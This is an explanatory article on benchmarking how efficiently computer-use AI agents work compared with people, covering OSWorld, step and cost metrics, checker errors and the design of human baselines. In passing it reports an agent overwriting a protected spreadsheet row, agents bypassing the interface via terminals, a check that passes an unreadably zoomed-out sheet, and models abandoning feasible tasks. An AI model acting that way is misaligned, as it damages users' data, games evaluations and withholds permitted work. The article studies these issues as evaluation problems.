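# Measuring how efficiently AI agents use computers compared with humans

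## How AI agents operate a computer, and what efficiency means

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software, usually by reading the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. It can fill in web forms, edit spreadsheets and change settings in programs designed for people. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on the outcome. The main result they report is nearly always the success rate, the share of tasks that pass the check. The success rate doesn't measure efficiency, which is how much time, input, computation and money the agent uses, and how that compares with a person doing the same task.

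*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) is a study of how fast agents work on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. In one example, first reported in 2025, an agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. The study estimates that a person with introductory computer experience should need under 30 seconds, which would make the agent at least 24 times slower, though the human time was not measured. More recent timings show a smaller gap, but on far smaller tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as the matched human reference and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. The slowest averaged 71.8 seconds per successful task, which implies a human reference of around three seconds.

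### The loop

At the centre of the agent is a vision-language model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model never touches the computer itself. A separate program stands between the two, and the developer guides from the two big vendors, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, describe much the same cycle:

1. The program captures the screen and sends it to the model, along with the user's request and the history of the attempt so far.
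2. The model returns an action, for instance a left click at the point 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top.
3. The program carries out the click, usually on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt).
4. The program captures the screen again and goes back to the model, until the model asks for no further action or the attempt hits a step limit.

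Benchmarks differ greatly in how many steps they allow an agent to take. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stopped its agents after 15 steps, while *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), whose tasks are much longer, allows 500.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the observation at turn $t$, $m_t$ is the agent's memory at that turn, and $a_t$ is the action it takes next. $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which in practice is mostly the model. The $\sim$ means that the action is drawn from a probability distribution, so two runs that start from the same screen can diverge.

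Both the formula and the real system move in discrete steps. The agent gets a screenshot, waits for the model, acts, and gets another screenshot, so it misses anything that appears only briefly in between. A person watches the screen the whole time and can correct a bad drag halfway through. Each step also requires at least one model call, and model calls take up most of an agent's running time. An agent that makes thirty small inputs may therefore have to wait for the model thirty times.

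### What the agent receives

The observation $o_t$ usually takes one of three forms, or a mixture of them. The simplest is a screenshot, which in OSWorld measures 1920 by 1080 pixels. It is the closest to what a person sees, but the model must do all the grounding, which means turning an intention such as "click Save" into the right place on the screen.

An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on screen, with their roles, names and hierarchy. Applications provide it mainly for screen readers. A Save button appears in it as an entry with a role, a name, a position and a size, so the model can read the button's coordinates instead of estimating them from an image of the screen. The raw tree in OSWorld can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so Xie and colleagues had to reduce it to a compact table before any model could use it. Abhyankar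 and colleagues found that producing the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the application had.

Set-of-Marks is a screenshot in which every usable element is labeled with a number. The model outputs the number of an element, and the program converts it into a position on the screen. This turns grounding into a choice from a list, which works well for buttons but poorly for tasks that need an exact point inside a photograph, because there is no element there to number.

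The form of the observation can change how many steps an agent takes on the same task. Abhyankar and colleagues gave one agent, Agent S2, a single task in each of nine applications. The task in the image editor GIMP took 49 steps from screenshots alone, 17 with the accessibility tree added, and 12 with both the tree and marks. In the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, the figures were 14, 50 (the step limit) and 10. One task per application is far too few to say which form is best, but the results show that a step count depends on both the model and its set-up. The choice of form remains open, and *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, evaluates agents with all three.

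### Actions and steps

An action is one basic input, such as a click, a drag, a scroll or an entry of text. In OSWorld, the model writes each action as a line of Python code. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at those screen coordinates, `write('text')` types, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. Three special actions involve no mouse or keyboard input. The model uses WAIT to let time pass, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible.

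Vendors define their own lists of actions that agents can take. Anthropic's list has 17, and several of them send no input to the computer, such as taking a screenshot, zooming in on part of it, and getting the cursor's position. If a researcher counts every call the model makes, the total includes these checks, but nobody logs a person's glances at the screen.

A step is the unit that a benchmark counts, and it may be one action or one model turn containing several. For example, an agent searching for pictures of cats might click on the search box, type the words and take a screenshot. Anthropic gives almost exactly this sequence as an example of a "batch action", which the model returns in a single turn. The sequence is three steps if a benchmark counts actions, but one if it counts turns. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, counts each model turn as a step,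 and *OpenGCUA* (2026) counts each model call as one. In one of the set-ups in *ComponentBench*, a step can include up to four actions, and the paper warns that this makes the agent look more efficient when its step count is compared with a human reference.

*OSWorld 2.0* tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without batching, which allows several actions per turn. With one action per turn, the model averaged 318.4 steps per task and the same number of tool calls (a tool call is roughly an action here). With batching, it averaged 160.7 steps and 597.1 tool calls. Batching therefore roughly halved the work as measured in steps but nearly doubled it as measured in tool calls. The cost fell slightly, from about $35.80 to about $33.60 per task, and the share of tasks completed rose from 13.9% to 18.2%.

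A single step can cover even more when the agent writes code. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that operate the interface, with loops and conditions inside a single call. A loop that types into two hundred spreadsheet cells then counts as one step if each call is counted, or as several hundred actions if each interface operation is counted.

### Checking the result

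When the agent stops, a script inspects the computer. In OSWorld, each task's script combines a function that fetches the evidence with one that checks it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script retrieves the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine and looks for entries from Amazon. If the task was to fill in a table, the script reads the saved file and checks its contents. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions for 369 tasks. Thirty of those tasks are impossible because they require features that do not exist, and the agent gets credit on them for answering FAIL.

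The script checks only the final result. This was a deliberate choice, because some earlier benchmarks compared the agent with a recorded demonstration and so marked down correct solutions that differed from it. The success rate therefore doesn't reflect wasted effort, and an agent that spends an hour on unnecessary actions scores the same as one that completes the task directly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 took 59 consecutive steps that were irrelevant to its goal but still completed everything asked of it.

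### Effectiveness and efficiency

Ergonomics had separate terms for the quality of a result and the resources used to achieve it long before there were AI agents. The international standard ISO 9241-11 (2018), part 11 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, defines the usability of a system by three qualities, effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, which depend on who the users are, what they want to get done and the setting they work in. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is "resources used in relation to the results achieved", and typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept it in force.

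These definitions assume a human user, so they need some changes to fit an agent. Satisfaction no longer applies, at least for the agent. Human effort has no direct counterpart, and the closest equivalent is computation. The phrase "in relation to the results achieved" applies to agents unchanged, and it matters because an agent that gives up at once uses almost nothing but is not efficient. In *HealthAdminBench*, the low step counts of two models were not evidence of shorter routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest steps of any model, but its trajectories, the records of what it observed and did, showed that it tended to abandon tasks when it struggled, while other models kept trying until they ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 also had a low count because it packed several actions into each turn.

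In practice, researchers measure efficiency by four quantities: actions or steps, time, computation, and money. The number of actions or steps looks easiest to compare with a person's, since people also click and type. Users notice elapsed time. Bai and colleagues distinguish step latency, the time for one pass through the loop, from end-to-end latency, which runs from the start of the task to success or failure. Model calls and tokens measure computation and have no human equivalent. The monetary cost depends largely on tokens. *OpenGCUA*, for example, multiplies the tokens a model reads and writes by the model's published prices, applying the discount for input that the provider has already stored.

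The four need not agree. Wang and colleagues ran several agents on 305 long desktop tasks, and three of them finished within four tasks of one another:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | 23,493 | $3.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | 39,595 | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | 41,377 | $0.51 |

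Sol needs 30% fewer steps than Opus 5, so it is more efficient by that measure, but Opus 5 writes about 40% fewer tokens and costs roughly a third as much. Of Sol, Opus 5 and Luna, Sol takes the fewest steps, Opus 5 writes the fewest tokens, and Luna costs the least. Sol costs almost nineteen times as much as Luna even though the two write nearly the same number of tokens, mostly because OpenAI charges more for Sol. A price cut would make Sol cheaper without changing how it operates the computer.

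The table does not include elapsed time. For users who mind waiting, Wang and colleagues suggest looking at steps and output tokens together, since both add to the delay. Of Opus 5 and Sol, one takes fewer steps and the other produces fewer output tokens, so only timing them would show which is faster.

### The same result by different means

Agents all work in the same loop, but people don't, and the difference grows once an agent can write code. To double-space the two paragraphs in the earlier example, a person drags the mouse across them and picks double spacing from a menu. An agent might imitate that, click by click, or it might run a script that opens the document file and changes the spacing value without using the word processor's menus.

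Agents differ widely in how much they use alternatives to the graphical interface. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its budget to code, file operations and direct requests to other programs. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these methods and 37% to the graphical interface.

A check on the final state correctly passes both versions of the line-spacing job. ISO notes that goals are independent of the means used to achieve them, and what benchmarks call a task is closer to a goal in ISO's vocabulary. The two attempts produce the same finished document but have little else in common. The person's log contains a mouse path, some pauses and a few clicks, while the agent's contains a block of code. Dividing the number of inputs in one log by the number in the other therefore compares counts of different kinds of things.

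## Choosing the tasks

Much of a comparison between agents and people depends on the tasks, including whether an agent can use a script instead of the mouse. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in the corrected version of OSWorld but only 20.6% of those in *OSWorld 2.0*. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong built both benchmarks, and both use real desktop software. The main difference is that the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are far longer. Depending on which score they saw, readers might conclude that agents have nearly mastered desktop work or that they usually fail at it.

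### OSWorld and the human success rate

Some of OSWorld's 369 tasks came from its makers and others from forums, tutorials and similar sources. Each task has a configuration file that prepares an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine before the agent starts. One task starts with a slide presentation open, and the user asks for a copy of the last two slides. Other tasks start from an empty desktop. Eight tasks need Google Drive and may fail during set-up, so Xie and colleagues let testers leave them out, and many published results cover only the other 361.

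Most of the tasks are small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, went through all of them for *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?* (2025). According to the action counts in *OSWorld-Human*, the median task takes six actions. One such task is to fill the background layer of a picture, already open in GIMP, with green. About 12% of tasks take more than 20 actions and 5% take more than 50. One task that takes 104 actions is to mark a batch of multiple-choice English exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

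The human testers for the 2024 release were college students. They took a median of about two minutes per task and completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%.

OSWorld's tasks had gone through four rounds of checks, but XLANG Lab later collected about 300 further problems that outside institutions had found. Some came from websites. Google and shopping sites, for example, blocked the agent as a robot or showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Such problems lower the agent's score but mostly don't affect the person's. In July 2025 the lab released OSWorld-Verified, with corrected tasks and results from its own runs under uniform settings.

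Agents have passed the human score of 72.36% on the corrected tasks. The earliest result above it in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' dated results, is 72.6% in December 2025, by an agent that made ten attempts at each task and picked one. In February 2026 another agent reached 74.5% with a single attempt, though it could also run code. By late April two models, Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) and Holo3 (80.4%), had passed the human score with neither a code tool nor repeated attempts. In August Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. The highest verified result is 90.2%, from the company Intelligence Indeed, whose agent can run code.

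The students worked on the original tasks and the agents on the corrected version, so these figures don't quite show agents beating people at the same tasks. Epoch AI assumes that the students failed for several reasons, including unclear instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. Repairing the faulty tasks would presumably have raised the students' score too. It is therefore unclear whether an agent scoring 73% would have beaten the students on the same version. The case is much stronger for an agent scoring 86%, but the size of its lead is still uncertain.

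An agent's score can also change when the model stays the same. When Anthropic revised its harness, the program that connects a model to the computer, the score of Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects reported results. The same site lists 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba measured itself. A gap of two or three points between agents therefore means little unless the same tester ran both. Changing the tasks and the scoring method can have a larger effect. Opus 5 drops from 83.4% to 75.7% on the task set that Wang and colleagues use.

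### OSWorld 2.0 and the length of a task

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to read the guidelines, find the right amounts in receipts, match them with bank charges, look up employee details in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, taking ideas from Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own work. A language model also proposed tasks, but its proposals tended to have unrealistic files and to string unrelated operations together.

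By the annotators' estimates, a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, against two minutes in OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7's average of about 318 tool calls per task compares with about 30 on the older benchmark. Human time therefore grew about 48-fold while the number of calls grew only about 11-fold, and this alone can reverse a comparison of speed. Suppose that an agent needs ten seconds for each call on both benchmarks:

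| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 2 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Agent's tool calls | 30 | 318 |
| Agent's time at 10 seconds per call | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Agent's time divided by human time | 2.5 | 0.55 |

The same agent would take two and a half times as long as a person on OSWorld but about half as long on OSWorld 2.0. This calculation is rough because it compares median human times with average call counts, and most of the attempts behind the 318 calls ended with the task unfinished. The direction of the change still makes sense, because in a long workflow a person presumably spends much of the time reading, comparing documents and deciding, which takes minutes but few clicks.

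Success also depends on task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10%, and on longer ones the completion rate fell to zero. XLANG Lab could have published a noticeably higher or lower headline figure for the same agents by choosing tasks of other lengths. People show no matching decline because the lab required two annotators to complete each task before adding it to the benchmark, and removed tasks that stayed infeasible.

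Some tasks that take people little time are still hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, although this group is small. On one hotel booking site, a pop-up keeps moving around the page. A person closes it easily, but the agent clicks where the pop-up was in the last screenshot.

### Complete tasks and partial credit

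OSWorld 2.0 scores each task with about 27 weighted checks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent when the benchmark was released, passed every check on 20.6% of tasks (its completion rate) and passed 54.8% of the checks on average (its partial score). Epoch AI charts the completion rate, which is the only one of the two comparable to the success rate on OSWorld.

The two scores have a simple relation. Let $B$ be the completion rate, $P$ the partial score, and $u$ the average partial score on the unfinished tasks. Then

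$$P = B + (1-B)\,u$$

For Opus 4.8, $u = (0.548 - 0.206)/(1 - 0.206) \approx 0.43$, so it earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it failed to finish.

Later reports give agents scores above 60%, but these are partial scores, which are easy to misread. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, mistook the 73% score of an agent called Sai for a success rate and inferred that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human help. Sai's developer, Simular, reported a completion rate of 28.25%, which Steel.dev notes next to the score. By the formula above, Sai earned about 62% of the credit on the tasks it left unfinished, and someone would still have to find and finish the remaining work.

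The table sets the newest figures beside those from June.

| Agent | Completion rate | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab's run, June release |
| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
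| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, offline subset of the August release |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic's table, offline set of OSWorld 2.1 |

The closest match for the 20.6% is 44.33%, from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a partner in building the benchmark. The completion rate has therefore more than doubled since June, though the agent still leaves over half of the tasks unfinished. Even this comparison needs some care, because the leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.43% complete and a partial score of 68.31%, and no explanation for the difference. Also, 44.33% can't be a share of 108 tasks, since 47 tasks would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%. The run probably left out some tasks or averaged several attempts.

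Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the 89.3%, which is a partial score on a newer release of the benchmark. The same table lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%, about seven points higher than OpenAI reported for that model on OSWorld 2.0. Part of the apparent rise from 54.8% to 89.3% may therefore come from the change of release.

The step limit is also part of the task, and people have no such limit unless the researchers impose one. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7, which takes one action per step, partial scores of 20.3%, 39.8% and 49.1% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5, which takes several actions per step, scores 46.7%, 49.5% and 49.5% with the same limits. GPT-5.5's score is more than twice Claude's at 150 steps, but the two are nearly equal at 500.

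### Tasks that a script can solve

In its review, Epoch AI also examined how much of OSWorld needs the graphical interface. One author sorted every task, a second checked a random sample, and the percentages reflect how often the two agreed. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. Some of these explicitly require it, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. In about 30% more, the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. One such task is to fill every blank cell in a block of 120 spreadsheet cells with the value above it.

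A high score on OSWorld is therefore good evidence that an agent can get computer tasks done, but weaker evidence that it can use a graphical interface. Suppose an agent completes 72% of the benchmark, the same as the students. If that includes all of the 45% that can be done with a terminal or a script, the other 27% comes from the 55% that need the interface, so its success rate on those tasks is only 49%. An agent could also get the same overall score by completing all of the interface tasks and failing many of the scriptable ones.

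Leaderboard labels also don't reliably show whether an agent used the graphical interface or ran commands. An agent with no code tool can still open a terminal window on the virtual machine and type into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 do something similar when it installed Python packages for a task about organizing contact details in a spreadsheet. Other systems have built-in access to the command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that runs shell commands inside the OSWorld 2.0 machine, while the main official entries typically have only mouse and keyboard actions.

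Choosing longer tasks doesn't stop agents from bypassing the visible interface. In 216 attempts at OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about a third of the tasks. This can cause errors. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

Where a script works, it is often cheaper than using the graphical interface. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. When the top models used code tools instead of the browser, they scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost. If the agent in a comparison may write code and the person has to click, part of the measured difference comes from scripting,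 which would also help a person who can program.

### When the checker is wrong

A benchmark can score an attempt wrongly even when the task is well chosen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every attempt from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

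They found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of all failure verdicts, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken (the shares add up to 15.4% because of rounding). On WebArena, a web benchmark, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book but was marked as failing. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 failure verdicts (17.5%) were wrong, eight of them because the script missed a valid alternative solution.

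The numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 15.3% runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and on the 104 shared cases the four judges' individual estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. They are large enough to matter, though, if the two sides in a comparison have different judges. Let $p$ be an agent's true success rate, $s$ the recorded rate, and $q$ the share of recorded failures that were really successes. Then

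$$p = s + (1-s)\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

If an agent and a person both truly complete 70% of the tasks, their recorded rates can still differ when a script checks the agent's work and a human reviewer, who accepts any sensible solution, checks the person's. With $q = 0.107$, the agent's recorded rate is 66.4%, so the person appears 3.6 points better even though the two are equal. With $q = 0.140$, the share of checker errors in the OSWorld sample, the false gap grows to 4.9 points.

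Broken tasks also distort measures of effort. If an agent needs 20 steps for each of 95 tasks, but keeps trying until it reaches a 100-step limit on five others that are impossible by accident, its average rises from 20 to 24 steps. A person who sees that a task can't be done will probably say so and stop, and the researchers may then drop that task from the human average but not the agent's.

Checker errors may also matter more as agents improve. If the checkers for 5% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, they would account for at most an eighth of the failures of an agent with a recorded success rate of 60%, since it fails 40% of the tasks. For an agent at 90%, they could account for half. A ranking of the strongest agents could then depend largely on which of them solve tasks in the way the checkers accept.

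The errors described so far all involve correct work that a checker rejects. Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how often checkers accept incorrect work. Epoch AI describes an example from OSWorld, in which the cells of a spreadsheet are too large and the user wants to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. A human reviewer would probably fail a person for that. Without an audit of the passes as well, it is unknown whether checkers overstate or understate success overall.

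### What a usable task set needs

A fair comparison starts with tasks whose end state a script can check, and a script that accepts every result the instruction allows and no others. In Dong and colleagues' sample, only WorkArena had no wrong verdicts. Its scripts check records and fields in a business database, which is easier than judging a picture or a free-text answer. For harder cases, Dong and colleagues recommend testing each checker on both correct and incorrect results. The OSWorld 2.0 team did some of this. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring, people solved the tasks again, and the lab then ran several strong agents to find unplanned solutions. The team wanted to avoid flaws such as a script that checks only the places along a route when the task asks for the shortest walking route, so that a driving route would pass. People's finished files should go through the same script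 as the agents' files, and the same reviewers should settle disputed attempts by both.

The set also needs a range of lengths, with enough tasks at each length that both people and agents can finish. A completion rate of 20.6% on 108 tasks leaves about 22 finished attempts to time, and most of those will be short. Researchers should report results separately for each length, since the ratio of agent time to human time can change a lot with length. Artificial Analysis regards its 52 office tasks as solved because success rates on them no longer separate the top models. Such tasks are useful for measuring efficiency, because when every agent finishes nearly all of them, the agents' times and costs cover nearly the same tasks.

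Tasks must require an interface if the claim is about using one. Removing the code tools helps, but on a full desktop the agent can still open a terminal. It is safer to choose tasks in which the interface itself matters, such as closing the moving pop-up or building an edit on a video editor's timeline. If the claim is about getting work done by any means, code is fair, and the human participants should be free to use it too. Tasks can also require both the interface and code. Each of the 114 tasks in WeaveBench, one of the benchmarks in Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, combines work in the graphical interface with commands or code.

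Finally, the human and the agent need to start with the same release of the tasks, the same open files and the same instruction. Some OSWorld tasks require the administrator's password, which a person at their own computer would know but an agent has to get from the tester. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, so a student in 2024 and an agent in 2026 were doing different tasks. OSWorld 2.0 avoids most of this problem by running its own copies of 31 sites. It also sends new messages during some tasks. If a message arrives after a fixed number of minutes, the faster worker will have more to redo. Sending it when the worker reaches a particular stage would give both the same task.

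## Choosing and timing the humans

"Human level" has no fixed meaning in research on computer-use agents. It can refer to the performance of a newcomer trying a task for the first time, an ordinary user with some practice, or a professional who works in the program all day. Some comparisons use the best of several human attempts, and others use the shortest sequence of actions an annotator can find, even if nobody has carried it out at normal speed.

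Suppose an agent takes 90 seconds and 12 actions to add a table of contents to a long report. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Human reference | Time | Actions | Agent's time divided by human time | Agent's actions divided by human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, first attempt | 180 s | 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised user | 60 s | 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Professional | 45 s | 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
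| Professional, best of five attempts | 36 s | 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortest path an annotator can find | none | 6 | none | 2.0 |

The agent takes half as long as the newcomer but two and a half times as long as the professional on a good run. The last row has no time because an annotator who writes down a path isn't timed. Abhyankar and colleagues, for example, constructed their human trajectories for OSWorld by hand, so the number of actions in them doesn't show how long people take.

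Allowing several attempts also raises the success rate. If a person completes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A person who succeeds 70% of the time would reach 97.3% with three attempts if the attempts were independent. The real gain would be smaller, because someone who misreads an instruction once will probably misread it again. Even so, humans and agents should get the same number of attempts. The first agent to pass the human score on OSWorld made ten attempts at each task, while the students' result is consistent with one attempt per task.

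### The students in OSWorld and WebArena

Xie and colleagues tested computer science students with basic software skills on OSWorld. The students had not seen the tasks before. Xie and colleagues say they were also new to the software, which is plausible for the image editor GIMP but harder to believe for the Chrome browser. The students' median time per task was 111.94 seconds, although a good number of tasks took 900 seconds or more. Their success rate varied little with the type of software, from 70.5% on everyday programs to 75.0% on operating system tasks.

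It varied much more with the length of the task. Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long people took, and reported success rates for the students and for an agent based on GPT-4V, a model from that time. The task counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Human time | Tasks | Students' success rate | GPT-4V's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 seconds | 106 | 84.91% | 16.78% |
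| 60 to 180 seconds | 148 | 81.08% | 13.12% |
| Over 180 seconds | 115 | 49.57% | 4.59% |

The students failed 102 tasks, and 58 of these were in the slowest group. Those tasks may have been harder, but confusing instructions could also have slowed the students down and led to wrong results. Either way, the median of 111.94 seconds comes from students who got more than a quarter of the tasks wrong, so it doesn't measure how long a competent user needs to do them correctly.

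WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 templates, which are tasks with blanks for details such as a name or a product. The students completed 78.24% of the tasks and took an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving something out, such as giving the travel distance instead of the travel time, or a customer's name without the email address. The other half were more serious errors.

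Xie and colleagues also gave 100 WebArena tasks to people under the same conditions as their OSWorld test. The success rate was 88% and the median time was 35.38 seconds. The OSWorld time was about three times as long, but it is a mean, which a few slow attempts can raise well above the median. For example, five attempts lasting 20, 30, 35, 60 and 405 seconds have a median of 35 seconds and a mean of 110. The two groups may therefore have worked at much the same speed.

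The gap of almost ten points in success is harder to explain. The two tests used different people and different samples of tasks, and one group may have been more careful. If the five graduate students had not misread or omitted anything, they would have scored about 89%. A human baseline on a web benchmark can apparently move by almost ten points even when the same kind of person is tested.

Zhou and colleagues gave the students largely the same guidelines as the agents, including advice to stop if a task seemed impossible. The students recognized every impossible task in their sample, but GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without the advice, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. The paper's headline comparison sets this 14.41% against the students' 78.24%, so only the students had the advice. This difference in instructions hardly matters when the gap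 is 64 points, but it could decide a close comparison.

### DeepMind's practised participants

An earlier claim of human-level computer use was based on data from people with far more practice. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an agent on MiniWoB++, a set of 104 small browser tasks. Most involve basic operations such as clicking a button or dragging a box, and one of the harder tasks is filling in a form to book a flight.

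The team recruited 77 people through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them a fixed hourly rate. The participants recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations in about 6,300 hours, an average of about nine seconds each. If everyone did an equal share, each person attempted each task about 300 times. They improved with practice. For example, most had never used a Unix terminal and needed training before they could reliably use one to find and delete a file.

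The agent learned by imitating the successful demonstrations and by trial and error, with a reward for completing a task. Humphreys and colleagues used "human level" to mean that the agent's mean score over all the tasks matched the participants' mean score. Neither the participants nor the agent lost points for being slow.

Although the averages were equal, scores on some individual tasks differed widely. The participants scored 0.88 on the terminal task, while the agent scored about zero. The agent also failed at a memory game in which buttons light up in sequence, because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a button lighting up. On a task with moving objects, the agent scored 0.88 and the participants only 0.18, most likely because of network delay between their mouse and the remote browser. A person at a local computer would not have had this delay, so the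 result is poor evidence that the agent was better at the task.

The two sides also had different information, even though both used a mouse and keyboard. The people worked from the displayed page, while the agent received the page's underlying structure as text and a list of strings it might have to enter. When the team removed the page structure, the agent's performance fell by 75%.

### What researchers should report about the people

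Some guidance on human baselines is not specific to computer use. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) is meant for machine learning researchers, who often don't report how many people they tested or how experienced those people were. It cites one case in which the claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images was based on a single human annotator.

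Their first recommendation is to think about how people and algorithms differ, and to remove differences that the test isn't meant to measure. People get tired and forget things, but they also bring years of outside experience. The second is to give both sides the same trials, or at least trials matched in difficulty. The third is to follow normal practice in psychology, which covers most of the decisions about the people themselves:

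- The participants should have the level of expertise that the claim requires, and should not belong to the research team, because its members already have ideas about how to do the task.
- A small pilot should check that people understand the instructions and that the pay is fair.
- Each participant should get the trials in random order, so that practice and fatigue don't always affect the same ones.
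- Easy trials with known answers should reveal who isn't paying attention.
- The results should include a measure of variation, such as a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval.

Cowley and colleagues applied this to an image classification task. They kept 134 participants after quality checks, paid roughly $15 an hour, and collected 50 responses per trial from different people. Collecting that many responses would be very expensive for desktop tasks that take an hour or more, so a computer-use study will usually need to use fewer people or fewer tasks.

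*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, also covers how researchers recruited the human participants, what resources the participants could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. Resources matter a great deal in computer use. For example, a newcomer to GIMP who is allowed to search the web for instructions sets a different baseline from one who has to try the menus.

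Benchmark papers seldom give enough detail about timing. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for vision-language models, of which 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit. Pay could also affect speed. An hourly rate like DeepMind's gives people no financial reason to hurry, while payment per task rewards them for working quickly and perhaps carelessly. A paper that reports human times should therefore state how people were paid, any time limit, and whether the times include failed attempts.

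By these standards, the 72.36% from OSWorld is only partly documented. Xie and colleagues describe the students' background and tested them on every task in the benchmark. But in their section on human performance, they don't state how many students took part, how the students were paid, whether the students could look things up, or how much the results varied. Xie and colleagues also repaired some tasks while the human and agent tests were under way. They still give 72.36% on the benchmark's website, although the tasks changed again in July 2025.

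A rough confidence interval is easy to add. The success rate corresponds to 267 of 369 tasks. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent attempts, the approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

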